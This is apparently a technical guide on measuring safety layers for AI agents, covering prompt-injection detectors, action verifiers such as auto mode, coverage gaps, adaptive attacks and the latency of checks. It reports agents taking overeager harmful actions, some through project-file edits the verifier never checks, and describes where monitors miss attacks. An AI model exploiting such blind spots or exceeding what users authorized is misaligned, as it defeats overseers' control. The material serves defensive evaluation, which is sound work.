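Seeing an attack's wording in training didn't by itself help PIGuard catch it. Its training set also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu later planted in τ-bench's product names, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of these attacks and 55.8% of those containing one of the nine new ones. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, had trained on instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched five of its training sources and found no attacks from any of the benchmarks.

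Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that are similar in form to its training inputs. The results for PIGuard and Horizon-Labs fit this conclusion well, but these are the only detectors with enough published training data to check. The results for other detectors fit it less well. Sheltron also trained on agent data but caught only 20% of AgentDojo's injections, while Prompt Guard 2, whose documentation mentions no agent data, did fairly well on both agent benchmarks.

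The false-block rate also depends on the form of the input, which can change when an engineer edits the harness. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's false-block rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, while the share of injections it caught barely changed. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, and labeling τ-bench's outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut Sheltron's false-block rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

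### Auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests

Workload matters just as much for an action verifier. In April 2026, Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on 128 requests that an agent could easily take too far. Each asked the agent to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services, or delete stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they covered, and how much damage a mistake could do.

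A fixed rule determined what the user had authorized. For example, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covered only that user's own job for that ticket. The cluster also had jobs with very similar names, which the agent was supposed to leave alone.

The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus judged each one against the rule, and a human who checked 50 of these judgments agreed with 44.

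| | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, allowed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, allowed | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the verifier (160) | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Never judged (93) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
| All actions (253) | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Ji and colleagues measured an end-to-end miss rate of 81.0%, while Anthropic reported 17%. The two rates describe different actions, and the gap between them is far too large to be chance. Anthropic's figure came from ordinary sessions in which someone had noticed that the agent was going too far. Ji and colleagues placed authorized and forbidden targets side by side, so a correct action and a harmful one could differ by a single letter in a job's name. They say the two rates aren't comparable.

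The verifier also lacked some information it needed, because it doesn't receive tool outputs. This would matter little for a command that deletes an entire database, but a great deal when the only question is whose job the agent is canceling.

Both of auto mode's rates depend on the workload. The miss rate might be closer to 17% at a company whose engineers give precise instructions in separate environments, but it could be much higher at one whose agents clean up shared clusters. The rates also come from a test that used one model, one run per request and an April version of the verifier, which Anthropic has since strengthened.

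### Counting the actions that nobody checks

Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode exempts from the verifier because a user can usually undo them. In this test, the project folder contained files that recorded the state of the cluster, the services and the storage. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it often edited one of these files instead. This accounted for 49 of the 78 misses on the file-deletion requests. The agent edited the files because that was the easiest way to do the job, not because it was trying to evade the verifier.

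A measurement therefore needs a figure for coverage, the share of harmful actions that the layer examines at all:

system miss rate = 1 − coverage × (1 − verifier's miss rate)

Here the verifier judged 91 of the 142 harmful actions (64% coverage) and caught 29.7% of those 91. The formula gives an overall miss rate of 1 − 0.64 × 0.297, or 81%. Even a perfect verifier would have missed the 36% of harmful actions it didn't judge. With the same coverage on a real workload, a verifier that misses 17% of the harmful actions it judges would let through 47% of all harmful actions.

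Coverage in ordinary coding is probably much higher than that, because most harmful actions there involve a shell command or an outside service. It could be low where project files control live systems, such as when a company keeps its server configuration in a code repository. A team can assess its own coverage by listing every way its agent can change something and marking which ones the verifier checks.

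The exemption also makes the false-block rate look lower. The rate was 19.8% over all actions but 31.9% among the actions the verifier judged. Exempting more kinds of action would lower the overall rate further, but auto mode would miss more harm.

### Other changes that move a rate

Error rates can change when an agent uses new tools or formats. *Parallax* (2026) tests a safety layer that includes a classifier trained on injection text. When the classifier checked every kind of tool call, the layer blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. In 14 of these cases, the classifier labeled an ordinary file change, email or web request as an injection with high confidence. When a different checker handled the calls the classifier tended to misjudge, the layer blocked none of the 50, although with so small a sample the true false-block rate could still be several percent.

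A detector's false-block rate and missed-injection rate can change independently. In *PIDS-Bench*, one detector's catch rate fell to 43.5% on text about code. Another's false-block rate rose to 25.2% on legal text, while its catch rate stayed the same. A team that tracks only one of the rates would miss one of these problems.

Detectors can give different results even for the same web page when its format changes. Chen and colleagues gave detectors each page as HTML, as Markdown, and as an accessibility tree, the outline a browser makes for screen readers. Any injected text was present in all three formats. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite falsely flagged 46% of clean pages in HTML but 26% as accessibility trees. In Markdown, models' detection rates were 14 to 16 percentage points lower for three kinds of attack, but only 4 points lower for attacks that openly told the agent to ignore its instructions.

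**New kinds of attack.** A threshold chosen on one kind of attack may work badly on another. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set thresholds for three detectors so that each flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then kept them fixed on other data. Miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%. The detectors rated the attacks they missed as almost certainly harmless, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught few of them, and an operator reading the logged scores would have seen no sign of a problem.

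Action verifiers' results also vary with the workload. Wu and colleagues also ran the six existing systems from their comparison on a benchmark of risky development requests, where 14.8% to 21.2% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% on the test with harm hidden inside ordinary tools.

**Other languages.** *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) took 1,220 labeled steps from AgentDojo runs and translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili or Amharic. The tool calls, their outputs and the correct verdicts stayed the same. The false-block rate or the share of attacks caught changed significantly in 39 of 77 combinations of verifier and language, compared with about eight expected by chance.

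When requests were translated, the rates of the largest commercial models changed by about one percentage point at most. Medium-sized open models tended to block more harmless steps, by up to 5 points, while some small ones missed more attacks. The catch rate of the worst fell by 7.4 points in Amharic. These averages can hide severe failures on individual requests. When one request was translated into Turkish, the share of its steps that one verifier blocked rose from 12% to 92%. Rewording requests in English had a smaller effect, so the language seems to be the main cause.

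One of the stable models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts with and without the user's request, so it may be stable because it doesn't use the request on these tasks. That works for obvious attacks, but a verifier that judged overeager actions this way couldn't check them against what the user had authorized.

**Model updates.** An update to the verifier can change its error rates, and so can an update to the agent, because the verifier then has different actions to judge. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study for OpenAI, tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the frequency of 11 of them changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Rates often varied more within the life of a single model than between models, though updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation.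 These figures are for chats, and nobody has published the equivalent for harmful tool calls.

**A changing base rate.** *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that the rate of detected injections in one collection of resumes fell from about 1.2% in 2024 to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. At those base rates, the precision of an unchanged layer with a 0.4% false-block rate and a 17% miss rate would drop from 72% to 58%. The paper suggests that applicants became more cautious. They may instead have become better at hiding the text, in which case the detector missed a larger share of injections and the true base rate may not have fallen.

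**Attackers who adapt.** Most workload changes can raise or lower a miss rate, but attackers who learn what a layer catches will raise it. Chen and colleagues tested seven agents with injections from real websites. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When an automated system could revise each injection in response to the agent's behavior, for up to 64 attempts, they succeeded on 31% to 95%. These rates are for agents, not safety layers. The higher rates also don't give the chance that a single attempt succeeds, because a task counted as lost if any attempt worked. Even so, a miss rate measured against fixed attacks is best read as a lower limit on the miss rate against a determined attacker. A test with adaptive attackers should report how many attempts each one had.

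### Replaying a deployment's own traffic

The best available test workload is the deployment's own. If the log contains the exact input to every verdict, a team can run any candidate layer on a sample of those inputs. People then need to label the flagged items, because real outputs, unlike Liu's, aren't guaranteed to be harmless. To measure misses, the team can plant attacks in copies of the same records.

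The sample should be random. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which builds a test set from a company's requests to its language models, finds that random samples preserve the real mix but contain many near-duplicates. Methods that select for variety distort the mix, because they treat near-duplicates built from the same template as real variety. The duplicates are the smaller problem for estimating a rate, because a team can treat each group of them as a cluster when calculating the interval.

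Replay works best for a layer that only reads text. A verifier that runs commands or looks things up needs the environment as it was at the time, and small differences can matter. Williams and colleagues replayed old conversations with a new model to predict how it would behave after release, and one kind of misbehavior was 21 times as common as predicted. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the replay environment and the real one. With a perfect replay, changes in the traffic would have thrown the predictions off by a factor of at most about 2.5.

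The team should report both error rates, with counts, for each tool and type of task, because an average can hide large differences. In Ji and colleagues' results, the miss rate was 53% for canceling jobs and 93% for deleting stored files. Deleting stored files accounted for 84 of the 142 harmful actions, which raised the overall miss rate to 81%. It would have been 75% if the four types of task had counted equally. Auto mode also wrongly blocked 13 of 40 harmless actions on requests to restart services, including repeated attempts at the same command.

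### Reweighting to the current mix

Separate rates also let a team update its estimate when the mix of traffic changes. Statisticians call this post-stratification, and *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) applies it to ratings of a deployed language model. For a false-block rate, the calculation is

reweighted rate = sum over classes of (current share of harmless calls × rate in that class)

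Suppose a team measured its verifier on 10,000 harmless calls in spring. By autumn, its agents are doing much more research on the web.

| | False blocks in spring | Share of calls in spring | Share of calls in autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 16 of 8,000 (0.2%) | 80% | 30% |
| Web requests | 24 of 2,000 (1.2%) | 20% | 70% |
| Overall false-block rate | | 0.4% | 0.9% |

The autumn false-block rate is 0.3 × 0.2% + 0.7 × 1.2% = 0.9%. This is more than double the earlier rate, although the verifier's false-block rate for each kind of call has not changed.

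The new estimate is less precise than the old one because it depends mostly on the 2,000 web requests. Each of these now has a weight of 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5, and each shell command a weight of 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives a formula for the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 10,000² ÷ 25,625, or about 3,900 calls. The 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 1.2%. If only 100 of the 10,000 calls in spring had been web requests, the effective sample size would have been about 200, and the team would do better to collect new data. The paper, which is about simulated customer panels, advises caution when the effective sample size is less than a tenth of the actual size.

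Analysts can easily get a more convenient answer by redrawing the classes after seeing the results. *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (2026) describes safeguards from online experiments that would also work here. The company running the experiments fixes the groups before the analysis, rejects results with fewer than 50 users in a group, and shows the raw figure next to the reweighted one.

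Reweighting assumes that the rate within each class stays the same when the mix changes. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) states this assumption formally for scores weighted to a deployment. The assumption would fail in the example if the agents had moved from a few well-known sites to thousands of unfamiliar ones. Reweighting also can't supply a rate for a tool that didn't exist in spring.

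To calculate a workload's miss rate, a team needs to know the current share of each class of harmful call. Teams seldom know these shares, but they can calculate the rate for several plausible mixes. Harmful calls that skip the verifier should form a separate class with a miss rate of 100%.

### When to measure again

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a track record describes one combination of model, prompts and harness, and that changing any of them makes reliability uncertain again. But a team that updates its system every week can't relabel thousands of calls each time. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of a company's evolving agent, recommends recalibrating after material changes to models, prompts, tools or the system that runs them, or after a lasting shift in the results. Its reduced test sets of 100 to 400 questions remained usable for five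 other families of agents without recalibration, so not every change requires a full new measurement.

A team could run its safety layer on a fixed set of labeled calls after every update, and also label a fresh random sample of traffic at regular intervals. Results on the fixed set show whether the layer has changed, while results on the fresh sample reflect changes in both the layer and the traffic. If false blocks rise in the fresh sample but not in the fixed set, the traffic has probably changed, and the rates for each class can show where. The fixed set will slowly become outdated, so the team should periodically add recent calls and rerun the current layer on the new version before comparing results.

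## How long one check takes, including the network

The delay a verifier adds depends on where it runs, but its errors don't. An agent in Frankfurt might wait 40 ms for a verdict if the verifier runs in the agent's own process, and 310 ms if the same software runs in Virginia. The vendor could truthfully advertise 40 ms in both cases, because a timer on the verifier's machine doesn't measure time spent on the network.

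The relevant delay for an in-path check runs from when the harness has an item ready to when it can act on the verdict.

### The parts of the wait

When the verifier runs on another machine, one verdict can involve eight steps.

| Part of the wait | What happens | Does a server-side timer include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the request | The harness packs the tool call and its context into a message | No |
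| Name lookup | The agent's machine finds the verifier's network address | No |
| Opening a connection | The two machines agree to exchange data | No |
| Encryption setup | They agree on keys, and the verifier's machine proves its identity | Usually not |
| Travel | The request crosses the network | No |
| Queueing | The request waits until the verifier is free | Only if the timer starts on arrival |
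| The check itself | Rules or a model produce a verdict | Yes |
| Return | The verdict crosses the network and the harness reads it | No |

Some of these steps usually add no delay, because the agent's machine stores a network address for a while after looking it up and can keep a connection open between checks.

O'Reilly's *Primer on Latency and Bandwidth*, a chapter of a networking textbook, lists four parts of a message's travel time: covering the distance, getting onto the link, being handled by routers, and waiting in their queues. A 100-kilobyte web page takes 40 ms to leave a laptop with an upload speed of 20 megabits per second, but less than 1 ms to leave a server with a gigabit link. A tool call is usually much smaller, so the time to get onto the link matters more for an input screen than for an action verifier.

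### The minimum set by distance

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. A round trip covers the distance twice, so

shortest possible round trip in ms = distance in km ÷ 100

Frankfurt is about 6,550 km from the data centers of northern Virginia, so a round trip through optical fiber takes at least about 65 ms. Improving the verifier's software cannot reduce this delay.

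Real cables don't follow the shortest path, and the equipment along the way adds delay. In June 2025, Microsoft's published median round-trip times between its Azure cloud region in Frankfurt and its two in Virginia were 90 to 94 ms, about 1.4 times the minimum for the shortest path.

Those figures come from Microsoft's own network, and the public internet can be slower. APNIC's *Why is the Internet so slow?!* (2017) reports that ping (simple round-trip) times were more than three times the minimum set by the speed of light. An agent on someone's laptop must also reach the internet provider's network. According to O'Reilly, this took 10 to 65 ms in American homes, depending on the type of connection.

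### Counting round trips

With the usual protocols, a new connection needs three round trips before the verdict arrives, and each one takes the full travel time.

1. The agent's machine asks to open a connection, and the verifier's machine accepts. This is the handshake of TCP, the protocol that delivers data completely and in order.
2. The agent's machine sends its half of a key exchange, and the verifier's machine answers with the other half and proof of its identity. This is the handshake of TLS, the protocol that encrypts the connection. In the current version, TLS 1.3, the agent's machine can now send its last handshake message and its first encrypted request together, as Rescorla, in *RFC 9846*, the 2026 edition of the standard, sets out.
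3. The request goes out and the verdict comes back.

A reused connection needs only the last of these, so

delay on a new connection ≈ 3 × round trip + processing

delay on a reused connection ≈ 1 × round trip + processing

The older TLS 1.2 needs one more round trip than TLS 1.3, as *TLS Handshake* explains. TLS 1.3 needs an extra round trip if the agent's machine starts with a type of key that the verifier's machine doesn't accept. QUIC, a newer protocol, combines the connection and encryption handshakes, which saves one round trip.

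A machine that has connected before can also save a round trip by sending its request with the first TLS message. Rescorla warns that this option, called 0-RTT, gives up some security properties. For example, an attacker who copies the request may be able to send it again. A repeated request for a verdict might only add a false entry to the log, but a team should check that before turning the option on.

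### An agent in Frankfurt and a verifier in Virginia

Suppose the round trip takes 90 ms and the verifier takes 40 ms to process a call. Suppose also that the address is already known, there is no queue, and the messages are short.

| Connection | Round trips | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| New, TLS 1.2 | 4 | 400 ms |
| New, TLS 1.3 | 3 | 310 ms |
| New, QUIC or 0-RTT | 2 | 220 ms |
| Reused | 1 | 130 ms |

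A check over a new TLS 1.3 connection takes 310 ms, including 270 ms for the network. Making the verifier twice as fast would only reduce the total to 290 ms. Reusing the connection would save 180 ms.

The next table assumes the verifier is closer to the agent. According to nicolgit, a blog about Azure, a round trip between separate data centers in one Azure region takes less than 2 ms, so the table uses 2 ms for a round trip within the same region.

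| Where the verifier runs | Round trip | New connection | Reused connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 90 ms | 310 ms | 130 ms |
| The agent's own region | 2 ms | 46 ms | 42 ms |
| The agent's own process | none | 40 ms | 40 ms |

A server-side timer would read 40 ms in every row. Within one region, the state of the connection hardly matters, and running the verifier inside the agent's process is only 2 ms faster than calling it over a reused connection. It also makes the verifier easier for a compromised agent to interfere with.

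Moving a verifier to Frankfurt won't help much if it then calls a model in Virginia. The agent still waits the 90 ms, now as part of the verifier's processing time. Distance also matters less when the check is slow. Moving a 1,500 ms verifier from Virginia to the agent's region cuts the delay on a reused connection by only about 6%, compared with 68% for the 40 ms verifier.

Long inputs can add round trips. A new TCP connection typically sends about 14 kilobytes, then waits for confirmation before sending roughly twice as much. A 100-kilobyte web page takes three bursts, which adds two round trips. An input screen in Virginia would then need about 490 ms for its first page instead of 310 ms. APNIC lists this slow start, along with name lookup and the TCP handshake, among the reasons web requests took about 37 times as long as the speed of light would allow.

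### Keeping the connection open

After an agent's first check, the delay drops to 130 ms only if the connection is still open. HTTPX, a Python library for making web requests, closes a connection by default after it has been idle for 5 seconds. An agent's model can easily spend longer than that on its next step, and a tool such as a test suite can run for minutes. With that default, an agent whose checks are ten seconds apart would wait 310 ms every time.

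If half of an agent's checks come after a long pause, the average delay is 220 ms, although each check is either faster or slower than that. Reporting the checks that follow a long pause separately from the rest is more useful, because it shows how much time the team could save by keeping connections open.

Raising the client's idle limit is the simplest fix, but the verifier's machine may have its own limit. The harness can also open the connection while the agent's model is still writing its tool call, so that the 180 ms of handshakes overlaps with the writing.

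### Published delays and what they include

Published delays for a single check range from less than a tenth of a millisecond to several seconds. Much of this difference is real, since applying a few rules takes far less computation than running a language model. But the measurements also start and stop at different points.

Rule engines that run beside the agent have the fastest reported times. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) measured rules inside the agent's own process, with no network. Checking the rules took a median of 0.009 ms. With trust checks and a tamper-evident log, the median was 0.07 ms, and writing the log took about two-thirds of that time. Increasing the number of rules from 1 to 100 added about 0.014 ms.

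AI Agent Assembly's *PolicyService CheckAction RPC* (2026) tested a rule engine in a separate process on the same machine. A request over an open connection took about 0.08 ms on average. When ten clients together sent 1,000 requests a second, the median was 0.14 ms and the slowest of 60,000 requests took almost 11 ms. Network distance didn't contribute to that increase, because the messages never left the machine.

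In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) measured a firewall for tool calls that combines pattern matching with written policies. It added a median of 8.3 ms over 1,000 consecutive calls. This measurement covers more than the other two, including the code that intercepts the call and a web request to the firewall, but the firewall ran on a local deployment. The 8.3 ms also excludes human review. When a call needs approval, the agent's side checks every two seconds for a person's decision, which adds an average of about one second after the decision.

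Checks that use a language model are much slower. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) gave the same test calls to models on a local machine and to GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI hosts. The ranges below cover the Chinese and English versions of the test.

| Model | Where it ran | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| BART-MNLI, a text classifier | Local processor | 204–258 ms |
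| Qwen3.5-4B | Local graphics card | 482–497 ms |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Local graphics card | 639–723 ms |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Local graphics card | 883–1,163 ms |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI's servers | 1,023–1,127 ms |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Local graphics card | 1,981–2,166 ms |

The small local models took roughly 200 to 700 ms per check. But Qwen3.5-9B took about twice as long as the hosted model, even though it ran locally and its requests never crossed the internet.

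Most of that time went into generating an explanation the harness didn't need. Ge prompted the model for "allow" or "block" on the first line, followed by a sentence of explanation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the explanation takes longer than the verdict. When Ge lowered the limit on Qwen3.5-9B's answers from 50 tokens to 10, the median time on the Chinese test fell from 1,981 to 303 ms, and the model caught almost the same share of attacks. The first stage of Anthropic's auto mode avoids this delay by outputting a single token.

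With the 50-token limit, shorter prompts also lowered the median from 1,981 to about 574 ms. With the 10-token limit, the difference was much smaller: full prompts took 303 ms and short ones 280 ms. The short prompts didn't ask for an explanation, so they probably saved time mainly by producing shorter answers. Ge tried only 30 short prompts, and even the full ones contained just a task and one tool call, so the result may not hold for a verifier that reads a long session.

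OpenAI reports a median time of 1,481 ms for its own check on tool calls and outputs with the default model, gpt-4.1-mini. Medians for the other models ranged from 1,159 ms for gpt-4.1-nano to 5,911 ms for gpt-5-nano. The full gpt-5 took 3,994 ms, less than both of its smaller versions, so a smaller model isn't always faster. The check also returns a written description of what the agent is doing. If the model writes that description before the harness gets the verdict, a shorter answer might save time here too.

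### Why the published figures don't form a ranking

OpenAI doesn't state whether it measured the time on the client or on the server, or where the client was. If it measured on the server, the 1,481 ms excludes network time. If it measured on a client close to the servers, an agent in Frankfurt would wait longer than 1,481 ms.

The next table shows how long each local check would take if it ran in Virginia for an agent in Frankfurt, assuming the same speed and the same 90 ms round trip.

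| Check | What the clock covered | Published delay | Reused connection | New connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, rules and log | Work inside one process | 0.07 ms | 90 ms | 270 ms |
| AI Agent Assembly, rules under load | A request and answer on one machine | 0.14 ms | 90 ms | 270 ms |
| Yuan and colleagues, firewall | Interception, local web request and rules | 8.3 ms | 98 ms | 278 ms |
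| Ge, Qwen3.5-4B | A request to a model on the same machine | about 490 ms | about 580 ms | about 760 ms |

In the published figures, the small language model takes about 7,000 times as long as Microsoft's rules. When both are in Virginia and the connection is reused, it takes about six times as long. The three rule-based systems would be almost impossible to tell apart by delay.

Microsoft says its rules add less than 0.04% to the time of a typical model call, which it assumes takes 200 to 2,000 ms. That is correct for rules that run inside the agent's process. If a company ran the same rules as a central service in Virginia, the 90 ms round trip alone would add 4.5% to 45%.

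The share of harmful calls in the test traffic can also affect the delay. Ge also tried two models in sequence, with GPT-4o-mini rechecking only the calls that Qwen3.5-9B had blocked. The median delay was 2.8 to 3.0 seconds because about half the test calls were harmful, so most calls went through both models. On ordinary traffic, Qwen3.5-9B would block only about a quarter to a third of calls, nearly all of them wrongly. Most calls would then need only the first model, and the median would be closer to 2 seconds.

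Adding up delays from separate tests of each component can also underestimate the total. In Ge's tests, writing an entry to the audit log took a median of 4.1 ms when tested separately, but 16.5 ms in the complete system, where other writes were happening at the same time.

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAITLYN*, found a larger discrepancy in an input screen that sends two model requests at once. Each inspection took 2.1 to 2.5 seconds in one test, but the complete system averaged 5.17 seconds in another. Sent alone, the two kinds of request averaged 2.38 and 2.71 seconds. Requests that run in parallel should take about as long as the slower one, but 5.17 seconds is close to the sum of both. Liang and colleagues attribute such differences to how busy the model service was.

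### Measuring the delay at the agent

A team can avoid most of these problems by measuring its own system from the agent's side.

1. **Run the agent where it will really run.** A test from an engineer's laptop includes a home or office connection that the production agent doesn't have. A test from the verifier's own data center leaves out the distance.
2. **Start and stop the clock in the harness.** It should start before the harness prepares the request and stop when the harness has read the verdict. Both readings should come from the same machine, because the clocks of two machines can easily differ by more than the delay itself.
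3. **Send inputs of realistic length.** Logged tool calls and web pages are better than a short test message. The team can group the results by length to see whether long inputs take disproportionately longer.
4. **Separate first calls from later ones.** The test should also copy the pauses between real checks. A test that sends calls one after another keeps its connection open and never measures the 310 ms case. Many benchmarks also discard their first runs, as Microsoft's did with 100 of them. That makes sense for timing a rule engine, but over a network it throws away the slow first call.
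5. **Log the server's own time next to the agent's.** OpenAI, for example, returns a header called `openai-processing-ms` with each response, which gives the time it spent processing the request.
6. **Run the same tasks with and without the check.** The difference is the delay that the check really adds. It can be smaller than the time the check takes, because some checks run while the agent is doing other work.

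Server time makes the agent's measurements easier to interpret. In the Frankfurt example, the agent measures 310 ms and the server reports 40 ms. The remaining 270 ms is three round trips, which suggests a new connection. If the remainder drops to 90 ms on later calls, the harness is reusing the connection; if it stays at 270 ms, the harness is opening a new one every time. A remainder that grows under heavy traffic suggests a queue that the server's timer doesn't include.

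Copes's *Measure a transfer* shows how to time each stage of a request with curl, a command-line program for web requests. curl counts every stage from the start of the request, so a stage's duration is its reading minus the previous one. For a new connection in the Frankfurt example, the readings would be about 0 ms for the name lookup, 90 ms for the connection, 180 ms for encryption and 310 ms for the first byte of the answer.

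According to curl, a client can best estimate the server's response time by measuring from when it is ready to send the request to when it receives the first byte. Here the estimate is 130 ms, more than three times the actual processing time, because it includes a network round trip. Over long distances, it can't replace the server's own measurement.

Run times with and without the check have to be compared carefully, because a block can shorten the task. In one of Liang and colleagues' tests, in which every task contained an attack, Codex took 27.1 seconds per task without the input screen and 5.3 seconds with it, because the screen stopped many of the tasks early. Each inspection still takes a few seconds, and Liang and colleagues warn against reading the total as the time a scan takes.

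A team can prevent this by using harmless tasks and having the harness wait for each verdict but ignore it. The agent then does the same work with and without the check, apart from normal variation between runs. The team should also alternate between runs with and without the check throughout the day. If it ran all the tasks without the check in the morning and all those with it in the afternoon, delay from a busier model service in the afternoon could be mistaken for delay from the check.

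## Delay over a whole task, slow checks and timeouts

Few users would notice a delay of 130 ms, but an agent may wait for dozens of checks in one task. If the agent in Frankfurt makes 30 checked calls in sequence, the verifier in Virginia adds 30 × 130 ms, or 3.9 s. If the harness opens a new connection for every check, the added delay is 9.3 s instead.

These totals are based on every check taking the same time. In practice, a few checks take much longer than the rest and can account for most of the wait.

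### Adding a slow second stage

Suppose the verifier has a second stage, like auto mode's, that rechecks the calls its first stage flags. The second stage runs on the same machine and takes 1.5 s. It handles 8.5% of calls, the share of ordinary calls that auto mode's first stage flagged.

mean delay per check = 130 ms + 0.085 × 1,500 ms ≈ 258 ms

Thirty checks now add about 7.7 s on average. A task avoids the slow second stage only if all 30 calls pass the first, which has a probability of 0.915³⁰, or 7%. The other 93% of tasks go through the second stage at least once.

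The median check still takes 130 ms, and would even if the second stage took a minute, because more than half the checks skip that stage. The next table shows what happens if a team multiplies each figure for one check by 30. The last column assumes slow checks are independent of one another.

| | One check | One check × 30 | Actual delay over the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (p50) | 130 ms | 3.9 s | 6.9 s |
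| Mean | 258 ms | 7.7 s | 7.7 s |
| p95 | 1,630 ms | 48.9 s | 11.4 s |
| p99 | 1,630 ms | 48.9 s | 14.4 s |

Only means can be added across checks to give the right figure for a whole task. Adding medians leaves out the slow checks, and adding p99s assumes every check in the task is slow. Slow checks sometimes occur together, for example when the verifier is overloaded for an hour. The task's p99 would then lie between 14.4 s and 48.9 s, while its mean would still be 7.7 s. A team that wants a p99 for whole tasks has to add up the delays within each logged task and take the percentile of those totals.

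Brooker (2021), in *Tail Latency Might Matter More Than You Think*, prefers to measure several figures but recommends the mean if only one can be measured. He simulated a chain of services that each took about 10 ms, except for 1% of calls that took about 100 ms. The slow calls raised the mean by only 9% but made the variance of the total more than 20 times as large. He also warns against trimmed means, which discard the slowest results before averaging.

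In the two-stage example, the slowest 8.5% of checks account for 54% of the total waiting time. Brooker (2026), in *Lorenz and Little*, shows how to calculate this share from a log by sorting the delays, adding up the slow ones and dividing by the total. In his experience, it isn't unusual for the slowest 1% of requests to a service to account for more than half of the total. By Little's law, from queueing theory, slow requests make up the same share of the requests in progress at any moment. A shared verifier with a few very slow checks may therefore need about twice the capacity it would need without them.

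### Rare slow checks

A second stage adds predictable delay, while delays from a busy server or a lost network packet are harder to foresee. Dean and Barroso (2013), in *The Tail at Scale*, describe a server that usually answers in 10 ms but takes a second for 1 request in 100. If a web page needs answers from 100 such servers, 63% of page loads will take more than a second.

Their page sends its requests in parallel and waits for the slowest, whereas an agent usually sends its checks one after another. The chance of at least one slow answer is the same either way. For an agent with 30 checks, it is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. But an agent that gets two slow answers waits for one after the other, while the page would wait for both at the same time.

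### Load tests that hide stalls

The simplest way to test a verifier's speed is to send a check, wait for the answer, record the time and repeat. This method can hide almost all the effect of a stall.

Suppose agents send a shared verifier five checks a second, and it normally answers each in 130 ms. During a 200 s test, the verifier freezes once for 10 s. If the test program sends a check every 200 ms but waits for each answer before sending the next, the freeze delays only one of its checks. The program records one delay of about 10 s and 950 delays of 130 ms, so its p99 is 130 ms.

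The real agents would have kept sending checks during the freeze. About 50 would have arrived, the first waiting 10 s and the last almost no time. These are 5% of the 1,000 checks in the period, so the true p99 is about 8 s. It would be higher if the verifier then needed time to clear the backlog.

Tene (2013) named this problem in *Coordinated Omission*. The test program omits measurements when calls are slowest. His example was a published test of a logging program where each thread sent a message about once a millisecond. Ten calls had taken 536 ms each, and during each one the thread failed to send about 535 messages. When Tene added the missing messages back, at least 1 call in 2,000 took 268 ms or more, although the average call took a few microseconds.

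In *Open and Closed, Omission and Collapse*, Brooker (2023) simulated a server that took 0.1 ms for most requests and 10 ms for 1 in 1,000. With a single client that waited for each answer before sending the next request, the measured p99 was below 1 ms. When requests arrived at random times, whether or not earlier ones had been answered, the p99 was over 25 ms.

One reply to Tene points out that if the real system has a single user who waits for every answer, a test that does the same omits no measurements. This applies to a verifier that serves one agent working in sequence. For a shared verifier, the test program should send checks on a fixed schedule, whether or not earlier ones have returned, and measure each delay from the scheduled time. Tene also recommends HdrHistogram, a recording tool that can fill in the missing measurements afterwards. Another reply notes that this correction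 is optimistic because the missing requests would have put extra load on the system.

### How much data a tail figure needs

Even with the right kind of test, a high percentile depends on very few measurements. Torchia logged the following added delays for 847 requests over three days, though his description of the software doesn't match its maker's.

| | Added delay | Requests at least this slow |
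|---|---|---|
| p50 | 340 ms | about 424 |
| p95 | 1,240 ms | about 42 |
| p99 | 3,100 ms | about 8 |

If the requests were independent, the 95% interval for the p99 would run from roughly the 15th slowest request to the 3rd slowest. Some of the slow requests were clustered, so the real uncertainty is greater. This log has too few requests to estimate a p99.9, because less than one request would be expected to fall beyond it. To have 100 measurements beyond the p99, a team needs 10,000 checks.

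Torchia had set a limit of 3,000 ms on each judgment, and the p99 in the log is just above it. About 1% of the requests evidently ran into the limit, so nobody knows how long they would have taken without it. The log also doesn't include the mean, so it can't be used to estimate the delay over a task.

### When no verdict arrives in time

A harness needs a time limit for each check and a rule for what to do when a check exceeds it. Allowing the call turns a harmful call into a miss, while blocking it turns a harmless call into a false block. Let *τ* be the share of checks that time out, and suppose checks on harmful and harmless calls are equally likely to time out. If *m* is the verifier's own miss rate and *f* is its own false-block rate, the rates for the whole system are as follows.

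| Rule after a timeout | Miss rate | False-block rate |
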